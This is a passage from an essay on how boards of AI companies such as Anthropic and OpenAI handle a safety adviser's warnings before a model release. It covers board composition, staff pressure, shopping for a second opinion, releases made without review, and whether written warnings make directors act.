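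Anthropic's founders have less control than that. They choose only three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) appoints the other four, as Stokel-Walker explains. If all seven seats are filled and the founders' three directors back management, the adviser has to convince all four of the Trust's directors, because management needs only one more vote for a majority. The founders can't dismiss those four, which protects them if they take an unpopular view. However, the founders helped to select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The committee should send the trustees a copy of any unresolved dispute, so they know why a director they appointed is in conflict with the chief executive.

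At OpenAI no founder can outvote the nonprofit Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director of the company. The weakness is that, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors (Kolter and Paul Christiano) also sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and may want the next model for their own businesses. The SSC can halt a release by itself, but the Foundation's board could later change the committee's members or, after notifying the California Attorney General, its powers.

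Staff and investors can also defeat directors who have the legal authority to act, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider's report on the trial. Many employees own shares, so a long delay can cost them a lot of money. Even Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI as a safety researcher and is now its chief futurist, has sold more than $10 million of stock, according to Lopatto and Field.

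But postponing one model threatens people much less than dismissing a chief executive does, and employees don't always want to go faster. Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Directors are more likely to keep the support of staff if they can give them a specific technical reason for a delay that a competent engineer would respect. Providing that reason may be one of the most practical things an adviser does.

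### Ignoring the warning or finding a friendlier one

Sometimes the directors themselves resist the advice, perhaps because they have promised investors a launch or find the adviser tiresome. The easiest response is to hear the advice and do nothing about it, but the duty to record reasons makes this a little harder.

Directors should often seek a second opinion, since the adviser may be wrong, but they can also keep asking until somebody approves. To make this harder, the committee should tell the first adviser before it consults anyone else. It should give the second expert the same question and the same file, and give every director both opinions, along with the first adviser's comments on the second. Those comments should show whether the second expert is less concerned because they know something the first did not, or only because they used a less strict method.

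Management may also bypass the procedure by releasing a model without review. During the trial, Musk's lawyer asked the governance expert David Schizer to assume the truth of allegations that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. His answer seems right even for a model that turns out to be harmless, because directors who accept one unreviewed release will find it hard to object to the next.

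### Whether a written warning makes directors act

Directors' lawyers may advise against having the adviser put warnings in writing. If the board ignores a written warning, a plaintiff could later use it as evidence of bad faith, whereas without it the same decision might look merely careless.

Supporters of written warnings reply that if ignoring a memo is legally risky, directors will address the problem it describes. That is plausible, but the law doesn't require them to follow the advice. A board that discusses the warning, gives honest reasons for disagreeing and records them is in a fairly strong legal position even if the release goes badly. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives directors more reason to respond to a warning than to delay a launch, and some will simply have their lawyers draft a response.

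The Post Office case suggests that fear of liability can make matters worse. In 2013 directors worried about claims against the company when people with unsafe convictions needed someone to reopen their cases. In 2016 most of the board did not see the Swift review because of concerns about legal privilege. Each time, a written warning did little good because too few directors saw it or nobody had to answer it.

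On balance, the adviser should still put the warning in writing, because an oral warning is easy to forget and easy to soften when repeated. But the committee shouldn't count on the threat of a lawsuit to make directors act on the warning. It would do better to require each director to confirm having read it, and to forbid a vote on the release until the committee has answered it in writing.
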